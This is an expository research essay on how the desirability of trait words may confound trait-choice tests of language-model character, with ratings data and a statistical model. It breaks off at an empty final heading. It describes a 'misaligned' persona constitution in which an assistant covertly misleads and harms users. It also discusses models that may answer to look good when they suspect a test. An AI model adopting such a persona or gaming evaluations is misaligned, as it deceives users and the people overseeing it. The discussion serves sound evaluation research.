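# Social desirability of trait names as a confound in language model trait-choice tests

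## How a trait-choice test works and what it has found

Researchers use trait-choice tests to study the character of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model two trait names, such as "direct" and "diplomatic", and tell it to choose one and adopt it in a conversation. They repeat this thousands of times with different pairs, rank the traits by the model's choices, and take the ranking as evidence of what the model is like. The method grew out of work on character training, the part of training in which developers try to give a model a particular manner and values.

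A model's ranking of traits may reflect how desirable their names are rather than the model's character. Suppose a model is given an extreme pair, "honest" and "manipulative", and adopts "honest". It may do so because it tends to tell the truth. But people also use "honest" as praise and "manipulative" as criticism, and a model that has learned this from its training text could favour "honest" whether or not it lies when lying is convenient. Both explanations predict the same choice, so the choice alone can't distinguish between them.

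The researcher hopes that the model's choice reflects a disposition, which is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, whatever the behaviour is called. Psychologists set a similar standard for personality traits. According to *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a trait is internal, fairly stable over time and consistent across situations, distinguishes one individual from another, and helps to predict and describe what the individual does. The paper reviews research on language models' answers to personality questionnaires and concludes that the answers don't fully meet any of these criteria. A researcher therefore needs to demonstrate that a language model has a disposition, and a single choice between two words is weak evidence of one.

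Another possible explanation for a model's choice is the trait's social desirability, meaning how good or bad people in general consider the trait to be, which psychologists measure by collecting ratings. This makes social desirability a possible confound, a variable that changes along with the one under study, so that either could have produced the result. Suppose a model with a disposition to honesty would pick "honest" 99 times in 100, and a model without one would pick it 97 times in 100. Observing that choice would multiply the odds of the disposition by only 99/97, or about 1.02, so the researcher would learn almost nothing from it.

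### The protocol

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) introduced the version of the test that later work has reused. They used it to check the effects of their own character training. They trained three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards each of eleven personas, including "sarcastic", "loving" and "misaligned". For each persona they wrote a constitution, a list of roughly ten first-person statements about how the assistant behaves. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered prompts in character, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, they trained the small model on text it had generated by describing its own character and by conversing with a copy of itself.

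Maiya and colleagues ran the trait-choice test before and after all this to see what had changed. Each trial uses two words drawn at random from a list of 144 one-word traits. Both go into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt identifies the model as an AI assistant, presents the words as "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and requires the model to respond in the manner of one of them for the whole conversation. According to the prompt, the model does not have to state or justify its choice, because doing so would be "jarring and confusing" for the user.

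The model then receives a user message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The message need not relate to character; it could be a request for a recipe. The model replies, and a second model, again GLM 4.5 Air, judges which of the two traits the reply expresses.

Maiya and colleagues collected 25,000 of these judgments and turned them into Elo scores. Each trial counts as a match, as in chess. Points move from the trait the model passed over to the one it adopted, and more points move if the passed-over trait had the higher score. In the standard Elo system, a trait with a 200-point lead should win about three matches in four. In *Opening the black box of character training*, co-author Lambert (2025) compares the procedure to a tournament with thousands of head-to-head matches.

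A list of 144 words contains 10,296 possible pairs, so 25,000 judgments cover each pair between two and three times on average, while each word appears in about 350 trials. The test therefore provides a fair amount of data on how each word ranks against the list as a whole, but almost none on any particular pair.

The judge also has to infer the model's choice from the reply alone, so the chosen trait has to show there. A short answer to a factual question can easily show concision but probably not nostalgia. If a model ignores the instruction and replies in its usual manner, the judge still has to name a winner, presumably whichever word is closer to that manner. The score would then describe the model's default style rather than a preference. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend using human raters and comparing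 several judges. One source of circularity is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the in-character replies from which the small models had learned.

Maiya and colleagues used three wordings of the prompt to find out how stable the preferences were. They told the model to choose whichever trait "you would most like to adopt", to choose whichever "feels most like you", or to choose "randomly". The last wording is the most interesting here because a model that followed it perfectly would give all 144 traits similar scores, differing only by noise. If a ranking persists anyway, asking the model what it likes cannot be the cause. The ranking could still come from a disposition or from the favourable sound of some of the words.

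### Results before and after character training

Before any character training, the three small models differed considerably. Qwen scored higher on "methodical" and "formal", and Llama more often adopted a "colloquial" manner. Gemma leaned towards "excitable" and "enthusiastic", and its highest-scoring trait under the "most like to adopt" wording was "anxious". Few people would consider that a favourable word, so favourability can't be the only influence on trait choice, at least in a model of that size. Maiya and colleagues compared the three trait rankings by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average over the three pairs of models was 0.44.

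Training on the "loving" constitution raised it to 0.87. The scores also spread out. Most traits had started near 1,000 points, and after training many more were well above or below that, so the models' choices had become more lopsided. Maiya and colleagues describe the trained assistant as more "opinionated" and conclude that different models had converged on one persona.

That conclusion seems right within limits, but the set-up favoured it. All three models had learned from the same teacher, which followed the same ten statements, and the same judge scored them all. The constitution and the test also share vocabulary. The "loving" constitution describes a tone that is "calm, patient, and supportive", along with warmth, harmony and gentle guidance, and the list of 144 traits includes "calm", "patient", "supportive", "warm", "harmonious" and "gentle". Since the self-descriptions in the last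 stage of training restate the constitution, they probably used several of the test words to describe the models. Some of the agreement may come from training on those words rather than from a change in how the models treat people.

The test looks better in a comparison with the "flourishing" persona, a candid assistant that puts the good of humanity first. Its constitution is about as admirable as the "loving" one, and both pushed down negative traits such as arrogance. But the "flourishing" model moved more towards ethics and away from sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), whereas the "loving" model became more contemplative and gentle. A test that measured only how good a word sounds would have had trouble telling the two models apart.

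The "misaligned" constitution had the opposite effect, making the model more inclined to act "argumentative" and less inclined to act "remorseful". Lambert mentions gains for "demanding" and "blunt" under a persona called "depressing". None of the eleven personas has that name, so this is presumably the misaligned one.

The result is what one would expect of a malicious assistant, but it fits the constitution itself less well. The constitution describes an assistant that quietly enjoys harming people and hides it. This assistant is rarely openly hostile, gives advice that seems helpful but misleads, and influences people in a way that appears "calm, rational, and conversationally coherent". A model that followed this description closely would have good reason to adopt "supportive" as a cover, and little reason to be argumentative. Maiya and colleagues noticed that training on each constitution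 suppressed the traits opposed to it, although the constitutions mostly describe the desired behaviour. They infer that the models learn the spirit of the text as well as its letter. Another possibility is that training on the malicious constitution moved the model towards unfavourable words in general.

### Results on nine frontier models

Lambert expected tests of this kind to become common practice, but the public literature remains small. Lambert's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, describes character training as largely unexplored in public work as of mid-2026. The main follow-up so far is *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026), which used the same 144 words and the same judge to test nine models from nine developers, all current in early 2026. They included GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast. To save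 money, the researchers mostly used the smaller members of each family. The aim was to describe the models as their developers had released them, so nobody trained them towards a persona for the experiment.

Each model went through 10,256 trials, slightly fewer than the number of possible pairs. Each word therefore had about 140 matches per model, well under half as many as in the earlier study. The models' rankings still agreed closely. The mean rank correlation over all 36 pairs of models was 0.763, ranging from 0.636 between the Qwen model and Trinity-Mini to 0.906 between the Claude model and GPT-5.1. "Systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked near the top. "Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models and in the top nine for the other three. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for every model.

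Krishna and colleagues also measured, for each trait, how far its rank varied from model to model:

| Average rank of the trait | Mean standard deviation of its rank across models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

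Krishna and colleagues conclude that developers agree on what an assistant should and should not be like, and that a model's distinct personality lies in the middle ranks. Of the traits they single out there, "poetic" varied most, with a standard deviation of 36.8, while "playful" had one of 31.1. Part of this pattern follows from sorting the traits by average rank, though. A trait can average among the top 20 only if nearly every model ranks it high, and much the same is true at the bottom, so the ends of the table will vary less than the middle. They also take the tighter agreement at the top as support for the idea that training is better at amplifying traits than at suppressing them, but the bottom band is more than twice as wide as the top one, which weakens that comparison. Neither problem affects the finding that models uniformly rejected "foolish" and "sycophantic".

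They also grouped some of the words into "Assistant" traits, such as "precise", "factual" and "objective", and "Creative" traits, such as "poetic", "playful" and "sarcastic". Every model scored higher on the Assistant group. GPT-5.1 had the lowest Creative average, 757 points against a neutral 1,000. On the standard Elo scale, a trait with that score would beat one at 1,000 about one time in five.

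Krishna and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that many users missed when GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT and seemed colder. The two OpenAI models ranked the traits in broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.831), but "patient" rose from 79th place in GPT-4o to 17th in GPT-5.1, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. GPT-4o was also more sycophantic. This matches users' complaints and OpenAI's own evaluations, in which the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. Neither study has a closer check against outside evidence, and this one suggests that the rankings track something about how models behave. The check is loose, though, because OpenAI's figures don't cover patience or poetry, where the largest shifts occurred.

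Krishna and colleagues point to shared training text, overlapping pools of human annotators and similar safety constraints to explain why models from rival companies agree so much. They also caution that the judge may be biased and that they looked only at single replies, although a model's manner can change over a longer conversation. They don't discuss whether the models agree because some of the 144 words are more flattering than others.

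### Loaded words on the list

The 144 traits include neither "honest" nor "manipulative", so neither study tested the pair at the beginning of this section. Maiya and colleagues wanted a broad picture of interaction styles, and much of their list is fairly mild, with words such as "concrete", "literal", "tactical" and "metaphorical". But the list also contains positive words such as "ethical", "wise" and "respectful", and negative ones such as "arrogant", "foolish" and "sycophantic". Random pairing occasionally sets "ethical" against "foolish", but more often it sets a loaded word against a mild one. Every match counts towards the same ranking, so a word that wins because it sounds good moves up and pushes down words without that advantage.

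Maiya and colleagues designed the test with a different measurement problem in mind. Researchers usually study a model's personality through self-reports, in which the model fills in a questionnaire about itself, but earlier research had found that these reports correlate only weakly with how people perceive the assistant. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, had compared self-reports with behaviour in twelve models. They gave the models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether the model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma once the user disagrees. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and just 52% of those ran in the direction known from research on humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. When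 the researchers prompted models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophantic behaviour hardly changed (0.03, not significant).

It makes sense to ignore what a model claims about itself and look at what it does, and the trait-choice test partly does this. A questionnaire records a model as concise if the model says it is. In a trait-choice trial, if the model adopts "concise" and then rambles, the judge will probably pick the other word.

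However, the trait names are still in the prompt, and the model chooses between them before it writes anything. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a two-part protocol for studying values. To obtain stated preferences, researchers present two of 16 values without context and ask the model which is more important to uphold. To obtain revealed preferences, they give it 3,000 dilemmas in which it chooses between actions rather than named values, and they connect the actions to values themselves. Each choice counts as a win for the values that support the chosen action and a loss for those that support the alternative. Elo scores then rank the values.

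Maiya and colleagues took inspiration from studies of this second kind and call their own measure one of revealed preferences. In one respect it is closer to the stated kind, because the model picks between two bare words with no situation attached. The judge then infers which word the model picked from how it behaves in its reply. If the model picked "ethical" because the word sounds favourable, it will still reply in an ethical manner, just as it would if it had an ethical disposition, and the judge will record the same win. The reply also doesn't show that the trait extends beyond the conversation in which the prompt called for it. Han and colleagues' work with agreeable personas gives reason to doubt that it does, because the models took on the label but their sycophancy scores did not change.

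## How the desirability of a trait word is measured

To test whether a model chooses "ethical" over "foolish" because the word is more favourable, a researcher needs to measure how favourable each word is. Psychologists do this by asking judges to rate how desirable each trait in a list would be in a person, usually on a seven- or nine-point scale. The average rating is the trait's desirability value. Judges rate the trait in general, rather than describing themselves or anyone they know, so the value reflects opinion about the trait and doesn't show who has it.

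### Human ratings of statements and words

The psychologist Allen Edwards introduced the idea of social desirability to personality testing in 1953. According to the encyclopedia article *Social-desirability bias*, one group of college students rated the desirability of a set of traits, and a second group of students said which of the traits they had. The more desirable the first group considered a trait, the more often the second group claimed it. *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, a later attempt to reproduce the result, describes the correlations in this and another 1950s study as very high. Because the two groups were different people, no one could have adjusted a self-description to fit a rating they had just given.

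Desirability values are useful because, as Edwards found, one group's opinions predict another group's answers. But desirable traits may simply be common, so this doesn't prove that the second group exaggerated. People seem to think desirable traits are common. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 876 German words for describing people and found that more desirable words tended to be rated as true of more people (a correlation of 0.46).

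The classic values for single words come from Norman Anderson's 1968 ratings of 555 trait words. Anderson measured likableness, which is close to desirability but a little more personal. A study of first impressions on Facebook, *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information*, later repeated the procedure with 70 British undergraduates, who rated how much they would like a person described by each word, from 0 (least favourable) to 6 (most favourable).

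Wright (1998), in *555 Anderson personality trait words*, reproduced Anderson's full list, including how much the raters disagreed about each word. "Sincere" came first with 5.73 and "liar" last with 0.26. Many of the 144 words in the trait-choice test of Maiya and colleagues also appear there:

| Trait word | Mean likableness (0–6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| wise | 5.28 | 0.78 |
| warm | 5.22 | 0.77 |
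| patient | 4.78 | 0.84 |
| ethical | 4.76 | 1.07 |
| calm | 4.06 | 0.92 |
| precise | 4.00 | 1.02 |
| objective | 3.70 | 1.35 |
| systematic | 3.66 | 1.06 |
| methodical | 3.25 | 1.24 |
| excitable | 3.17 | 1.07 |
| blunt | 2.87 | 1.28 |
| anxious | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| argumentative | 2.27 | 1.12 |
| sarcastic | 2.10 | 1.14 |
| foolish | 1.40 | 0.91 |

"Honest" has a value of 5.55 on Anderson's list. The list doesn't include "manipulative", but "deceptive" has a value of 1.17, so a pair like "honest" and "manipulative" can differ by more than four points on a six-point range. Milder pairs can be uneven too. "Direct" has a value of 3.96. "Diplomatic" isn't on the list, but if people like it about as much as "tactful" (4.94), its value would be roughly one point higher than that of "direct".

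An average near the middle of the scale can mean that raters agree a word is neutral, or that some like it while others dislike it. "Discriminating" averaged 2.83, close to the midpoint of 3, but its standard deviation of 1.87 was the largest on the list. Presumably some raters thought of good taste and others of prejudice. Among the words in the table, raters disagreed most about "objective".

Anderson's values are also more than half a century old. Chandler (2018), in *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words*, collected new ratings and found that they correlated highly with the old ones overall, although the ratings of a large proportion of words had changed significantly. Anderson's list is therefore a good guide to whether a word is favourable or unfavourable, but it can't reliably show that two words are equally favourable today.

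Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) published a more recent set of values in *An English list of trait words*. They recruited 822 native English speakers in the United States, aged 18 to 65, to rate 500 adjectives from −3 to +3. Half the participants rated valence, meaning how positive or negative each trait was for them personally, while the other half rated social desirability, meaning how well the trait met society's expectations. Each participant saw 250 words, so each word received a little over 200 ratings on each question. They also mixed in ten invented words, such as "northeloomed", and excluded anyone who failed to recognise at least five of them as meaningless.

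"Trustworthy" had the highest social desirability (2.69), followed by "hardworking" (2.56) and "helpful" (2.55). "Racist" had the lowest (−2.70). Across all 500 words, valence and social desirability correlated at 0.99, so for most purposes it makes little difference which question a researcher asks. Only eight words had a positive average on one question and a negative average on the other. For example, "eccentric" scored 0.31 for valence and −0.30 for social desirability, and "introverted" scored 0.06 and −0.54. The raters apparently didn't mind these traits but believed that society did.

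### Language models as raters

These ratings cost money and cover a fixed list of words, so researchers have tried to obtain them from language models. In an early attempt in 2023, Hommel adapted a model that classified text as positive or negative. According to Leistner and colleagues, Hommel trained the model on human desirability ratings from 14 studies. Its predictions for statements outside the training data correlated at 0.80 with human ratings, compared with 0.66 for the original classifier.

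Leistner and colleagues then tried Hommel's model on their German words. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings for words in its training data, but only 0.65 for new ones. They also gave GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, the same instructions as their human raters and averaged 15 ratings per word. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ones. GPT-4o's ratings were more extreme than people's, with a standard deviation of 31.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27.6 for the human averages.

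The most thorough check so far is in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 100 statements from a public personality questionnaire, such as "Respect others" and "Have a sharp tongue". The models rated how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person", on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (very desirable). The wording of the question came from earlier research with human raters.

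Okada and colleagues had each model rate the statements 30 times. Each time, they shuffled the statements, split them into four blocks of 25 and sent each block as a separate request with no conversation history. This gave 3,000 ratings per model. The desirability value of a statement was the mean of its 60 ratings.

Both models were very consistent, with an average correlation of about 0.98 between repetitions, and the two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. These stable ratings could still be wrong, because a model that rates a statement wrongly will probably do so in the same way all 30 times, and two models trained on similar text may share the error.

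Okada and colleagues compared social desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human ratings. They drew 100 adjectives at random from the 500 that Britz and colleagues had studied and collected ten ratings of each adjective from both models. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.950 for each model, with confidence intervals from about 0.93 to 0.97. This check suits trait-choice tests well because they also use adjectives.

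The models may have seen the human ratings during training, which is one reason for caution. Britz and colleagues made theirs freely available online, and Anderson's have been on the web since at least 1998. Leistner and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o had encountered all of their descriptors. A model that partly recalls published values will reproduce them well but may do worse on words that nobody has rated. The drop from 0.92 to 0.65 in Hommel's model shows how large that difference can be, although that model was much weaker.

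A correlation of 0.95 also leaves room for noticeable errors on individual words. The mean human desirability ratings of the 500 adjectives have a standard deviation of 1.68. If the 100 sampled adjectives were similarly spread, a human rating predicted from a model's rating would typically be off by about 0.5 points on the scale from −3 to +3. The human ratings of two adjectives with identical model ratings would then differ by about 0.6 points on average. Over 200 people rated each word, so chance variation among raters explains little of this.

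Errors of that size matter a great deal for matched pairs, in which two traits should have nearly equal desirability values, though they hardly matter for separating "wise" from "foolish". Okada and colleagues used their ratings to build a questionnaire whose paired statements differ by at most 0.18 points on the nine-point scale, but a correlation of 0.95 with human opinion cannot guarantee so close a match.

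### Limits of an average rating

Desirability ratings tend to form two clusters, one favourable and one unfavourable, with few words in between. In the study by Britz and colleagues, raters most often gave socially desirable words +3, the highest score available, and undesirable words −3. A rater who has given "trustworthy" the top score cannot rate another word higher.

The same problem is worse in model ratings. Okada and colleagues collected 60 ratings each for "Respect others", "Remain calm under pressure" and "Treat all people equally", and every one was a 9. People might well have a clear favourite if they had to choose between these statements, even though the ratings are identical. A finer scale could help, as could asking raters to compare the top-scoring traits directly.

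The averages also depend on who does the rating, though this seems to matter little within the United States, at least for the groups Britz and colleagues compared. Men's and women's social desirability ratings correlated at 0.99, and age made no significant difference to the averages. Cultural differences are harder to dismiss. In the 1958 thesis *The stability of social desirability judgments*, Diers tested the desirability values behind Edwards's Personal Preference Schedule, a questionnaire in which respondents choose between statements of similar desirability. Edwards had based the values on ratings by American students. Diers collected new ratings from 226 Canadian students, 70 Hungarian students and 40 young female offenders in Canada.

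Ratings from all the groups correlated significantly with Edwards's values and with one another, but the pairs were adequately matched only for the Canadian students. Both results can hold because a correlation over a whole list depends mostly on the large gaps between good and bad traits, on which the groups agreed, while matching a pair depends on the small gap between two statements. The Hungarians valued order and aggression more than the North American students did, and affiliation less. A statement about order and one about affiliation that an American found equally attractive could therefore differ considerably in appeal to a Hungarian.

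Using a language model as the rater doesn't remove this difficulty. Leistner and colleagues consider GPT-4o a workable substitute for human raters of social desirability, but only for the Western, educated populations that psychologists usually study. Okada and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings for each new language, culture or field of use. Repeated ratings from one model are also weak evidence of how much people disagree. For example, a model could rate "discriminating" close to neutral every time even if human raters were divided on it.

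### Desirability for an AI assistant

All of these ratings concern people, but a trait-choice test tells the model that it is an AI assistant. The relevant measure may be role desirability, meaning how good a trait is considered to be for a particular role. "Concise" may be mild praise for a person but an important quality in an assistant that someone consults often. The role desirability of "deferential" is harder to predict. Neither word is on Anderson's list, but raters were lukewarm about the related word "obedient" (3.73) and disliked "submissive" (2.19). Some users might want an assistant to defer to them, while others would consider it a step towards sycophancy.

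Existing trait-choice results suggest that it matters whether people rate a trait's desirability in a person or in an assistant. Anderson's raters liked "methodical" (3.25) and "excitable" (3.17) almost equally. But when Krishna and colleagues tested nine frontier models, "methodical" ranked near the top and "excitable" in the bottom group. Likableness in a person can't account for that difference. It could come from a disposition to work methodically, or from the models having learned that people want assistants to be methodical. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how desirable people consider each trait in an assistant.

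The simplest way to collect such ratings is to keep the established procedure but ask raters how desirable each of the 144 traits is "for an AI assistant" instead of "for an adult person". A second group should answer the original question about the same words, because a comparison needs both ratings and Anderson's list lacks many of the words. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words*, which provides human ratings of 2,847 words on 24 dimensions, may fill some gaps in the ratings for people. Using separate groups, as Britz and colleagues did for valence and social desirability, would keep raters from inventing a contrast between people and assistants to match what the researcher seems to expect.

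The instructions also need to specify what kind of assistant the raters should imagine, because someone picturing a tutor may value "playful" more than someone picturing a program that edits files. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a general list of traits and separate lists for models acting as clinicians, models in elementary education and models that carry out tasks as agents. For ratings used to interpret the test of Maiya and colleagues, the instructions should probably describe a general-purpose chatbot, because the user messages in that test come from ordinary chatbot conversations.

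Even with a clear role, users will disagree about which traits they want. *LikeBench* (2025), which evaluates how likable a model is to individual users, treats directness, formality and conversation length as matters of personal preference. If half the raters want an assistant to be formal and half don't, the average rating will be close to neutral, just as it would be if nobody cared. Researchers should report the spread of ratings for each word as well as the mean, and check whether ratings differ between countries or groups of users. They should also let raters answer that they don't know a word or that it doesn't apply to an assistant, as many may feel about "nostalgic".

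Rating 144 words on one question should take around ten minutes, since participants in the study by Britz and colleagues typically took 36.5 minutes to make about 500 ratings. If the ratings of a word that divides opinion have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the standard error of its average would be about 0.09 points with 200 raters per question, and about 0.34 with 15, the number that Leistner and colleagues had for each word.

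Language models could then rate the same words for the same role, using Okada and colleagues' method of repeated, shuffled requests. The human ratings should come first, because the correlation of 0.95 applies only to traits in people. Models may be less accurate about assistants, and because they have been trained to behave as assistants, their ratings of what an assistant should be like could reflect that training more than public opinion. Researchers could detect this only by comparing the models' ratings with people's.

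## How desirability can decide a choice between two traits

A simple statistical formula for paired comparisons shows how a model's disposition and its preference for favourable words together affect which trait it chooses, and when a researcher can tell the two influences apart.

### A formula for one choice

The formula gives the log-odds of choosing trait A over trait B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. At log-odds of 0, the model is equally likely to pick either trait. At 1 it picks A about 73% of the time, and at 3 about 95%.

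log-odds of A over B = b(dA − dB) + g(sA − sB) + p

The strength of the model's disposition towards a trait is d, and the trait's desirability value is s. The weights b and g set how much each difference counts. The last term, p, is positive if the model favours A's place in the prompt and negative if it favours B's. Okada and colleagues score their paired questionnaire with a formula of the same type, in which each statement has a hidden utility and the answer depends on the difference between the two statements' utilities.

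The position term can be large. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, and presented every pair in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped when the options swapped places. For those pairs, p outweighed the combined effect of all other differences between the two options. Showing each pair in both orders stops position from favouring any one trait, but it also makes preferences look weaker than they are. If two traits differ by 1.0 and p is 2.0, the model picks the preferred trait 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other. The average is 61%, compared with 73% without a position effect.

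Apart from position, the choice between two traits depends only on their totals, bd + gs. Elo scores estimate these totals. On the standard Elo scale, a difference of 1 in log-odds corresponds to about 174 points. Suppose one trait gets 1.5 from disposition and 0.5 from desirability, while another gets 0.5 and 1.5. Both will score about 350 points above average. More trials would make the estimate of that score more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it came from disposition and how much from desirability.

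Knowing the desirability values helps only in part. If models tend to have the traits that people like, disposition rises with desirability, and we can write d = ks + e, where k is how steeply disposition rises with desirability and e is the part of disposition unrelated to desirability. The total then becomes (bk + g)s + be. A researcher who regresses trait scores on desirability values will estimate the slope bk + g, not g. A slope of 0.8 could come from a model that favours nice words but lacks the matching dispositions, or from a model that ignores how words sound and really is honest, patient and respectful. The regression can isolate only the term be, the part of the scores that desirability doesn't predict.

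### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "honest" has a desirability of +2.7 and "manipulative" has −2.3, on a scale from −3 to +3, and that g is 0.8. If the model is equally disposed to both traits, the difference in desirability alone adds 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.0 to the log-odds of choosing "honest", so the model chooses it 98% of the time.

Suppose the disposition term favours manipulation by 1.0. This is a substantial lean, since a model with no preference between the words would choose manipulation 73% of the time. But the total still favours "honest" by 3.0, so the model chooses "honest" 95% of the time, which most readers would find reassuring.

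The same disposition is much easier to see when the two traits are closely matched in desirability. If the desirability gap is only 0.1, a model with equal dispositions toward both traits picks the slightly more desirable one 52% of the time. A disposition term of 1.0 against that trait lowers the rate to 28%.

This also affects how much data a researcher needs. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 570 trials from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 95%. Detecting the difference between 52% and 28% would take about 65 trials from each. In the original trait-choice test, each pair came up only two or three times.

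Matches against neutral words reveal more about a model's disposition toward very desirable or undesirable words. Against a neutral word with a value of 0, "honest" would win 90% of the time with equal dispositions, and 76% with a disposition term of 1.0 against it. A full ranking includes many such matches, so it could show this disposition as a drop of about 174 points in the score for "honest". But "honest" would still score about 200 points above average, and a researcher with no other model for comparison would probably conclude that the model was disposed to honesty.

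### Where the weight on desirability comes from

A model could acquire a positive g in at least three ways, and they have different implications for its character.

One way desirability can decide a choice is through learned association. Training text may describe AI assistants mostly in favourable terms. If so, a prompt that identifies the model as an AI assistant, as the trait-choice prompt does, would make favourable words more likely. This could happen without the model wishing to impress anyone, and it would not be evidence of how the model will behave later.

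Another possibility is self-presentation, in which the model suspects a test and picks whatever will look good. Models can give desirable answers on request. When Okada and colleagues told nine models to make a good impression instead of answering honestly, the models' scores on an ordinary rating-scale questionnaire moved in the desirable direction on every trait. The trait-choice prompt doesn't mention a test, but an instruction to pick one of two adjectives is odd enough that a model could suspect one. Yazan told the models in the prompt that there was no right answer and that nothing was being scored, which may have reduced or increased their suspicion.

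The weight could also reflect trained values. Developers train models to be honest and considerate, and people like those traits. The effect of training a few specific traits belongs in d. But a model that has learned to be good in general may favour every trait it considers good, including ones nobody trained, and this would appear as a positive g.

A researcher could look for these differences by changing the test:

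| Source of g | Same behaviour, less flattering words | Different audience | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | The preference weakens or reverses | Little change, as long as the model is still an AI assistant | Little change |
| Self-presentation | The preference lasts only if the behaviour itself still looks good | The preference weakens when the model believes nobody is judging it | The preference strengthens if the model gains by looking good, and weakens if looking good is costly |
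| Trained values | The preference remains | Little change | The preference remains even at a cost |

"Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who avoids spending money, but Anderson's raters gave them likableness values of 3.72 and 1.43. If a model chooses "thrifty" but rejects "stingy" when each is paired with the same alternative, the more favourable wording probably explains part of the difference. The two words don't describe exactly the same conduct, though, so a proper test would need full descriptions.

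Some evidence suggests that format matters at least as much as content. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured the same characteristics with direct questions and with scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. The paper suggests that survey prompts may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. This would be self-presentation if the persona aims to look good, but it could also be just a different way of answering.

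Evidence is mixed on whether models choose answers to look good to an audience. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in various ways, and how often capable AI agents in general would. The models' estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This would be expected if the models were trying to look good, since only the answers about themselves can make them look bad. However, the models may also have learned to associate good behaviour more strongly with "you" than with AI agents in general.

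Yazan made a similar change and found that models chose some qualities more often for another assistant than for themselves. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the chooser, pride won 17.7% of its comparisons when the update was for "you" and 37.1% when it was for "an AI assistant". With Gemma 4 31B, satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1% to 41.9%. A model that presents itself favorably might well avoid claiming pride, because people like modesty. But a model trained to be humble could do the same, so this comparison can't separate self-presentation from trained values. The difference is evidence against a learned association with AI assistants in general, which should have produced similar answers for both wordings.

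*GenPT* (2026) varied the audience more directly by giving the model a personality questionnaire either in a job interview, with instructions to show its best self, or in a confidential counselling session, with instructions to answer honestly. Self-presentation should be stronger in the interview, but answers drifted upwards by almost the same amount in both settings. On an index where 0.5 means no drift in either direction, the interview scored 0.60 and the counselling session 0.61. This is weak evidence against self-presentation, partly because a higher score on a personality trait isn't always more desirable. A model might also treat any elaborate scenario as a test, even a confidential session.

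There is less evidence on stakes. In half of Yazan's conditions, improving one quality reduced the other, and no model chose any moral quality significantly less often as a result. With Qwen as the chooser, honesty rose from 50.0% to 77.4%. These results fit the prediction that trained values hold up under tradeoffs, but the tradeoff existed only in the wording of the question, so a model disposed only to appear honest would have had no reason to choose differently.

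### Scores before and after training

Maiya and colleagues used the trait-choice test mainly to compare a model before and after character training. This seems to solve the problem, because a word is just as desirable after training as before. If b stays the same, the change in a trait's total is:

change = b(d after − d before) + (g after − g before)s

When g doesn't change, the second part is zero and desirability cancels out, however large g is. But if training changes g, every trait's score shifts in proportion to its desirability. Suppose g rises from 0.8 to 1.0 in the invented example, dispositions don't change, and the average trait on the list has a value of 0. "Honest" then gains about 94 Elo points and "manipulative" loses about 80. A researcher could easily mistake this for successful training in honesty.

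Character training could plausibly change g. The "loving" constitution consists largely of warm self-descriptions, and a model that has learned to describe itself this way may favour pleasant words of all kinds. The "misaligned" constitution could instead reduce g or make it negative, which would help explain why "argumentative" rose.

A trait that training had no reason to affect, such as "respectful" for the "mathematical" persona, can serve as a check. Its likableness value is 4.83, compared with 4.65 for "logical", so if training raised only g, "respectful" should gain slightly more than "logical". If only "logical" rises, a general preference for favourable words can't explain it. Training might still have taught the model the word without the behaviour, since the persona's constitution includes approaching problems logically.

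Comparing two trained personas protects better against the desirability confound than comparing either with the original model, as long as training changed g by a similar amount in both. That is more likely for "loving" and "flourishing" than for "loving" and "misaligned".

### Desirability in the published rankings

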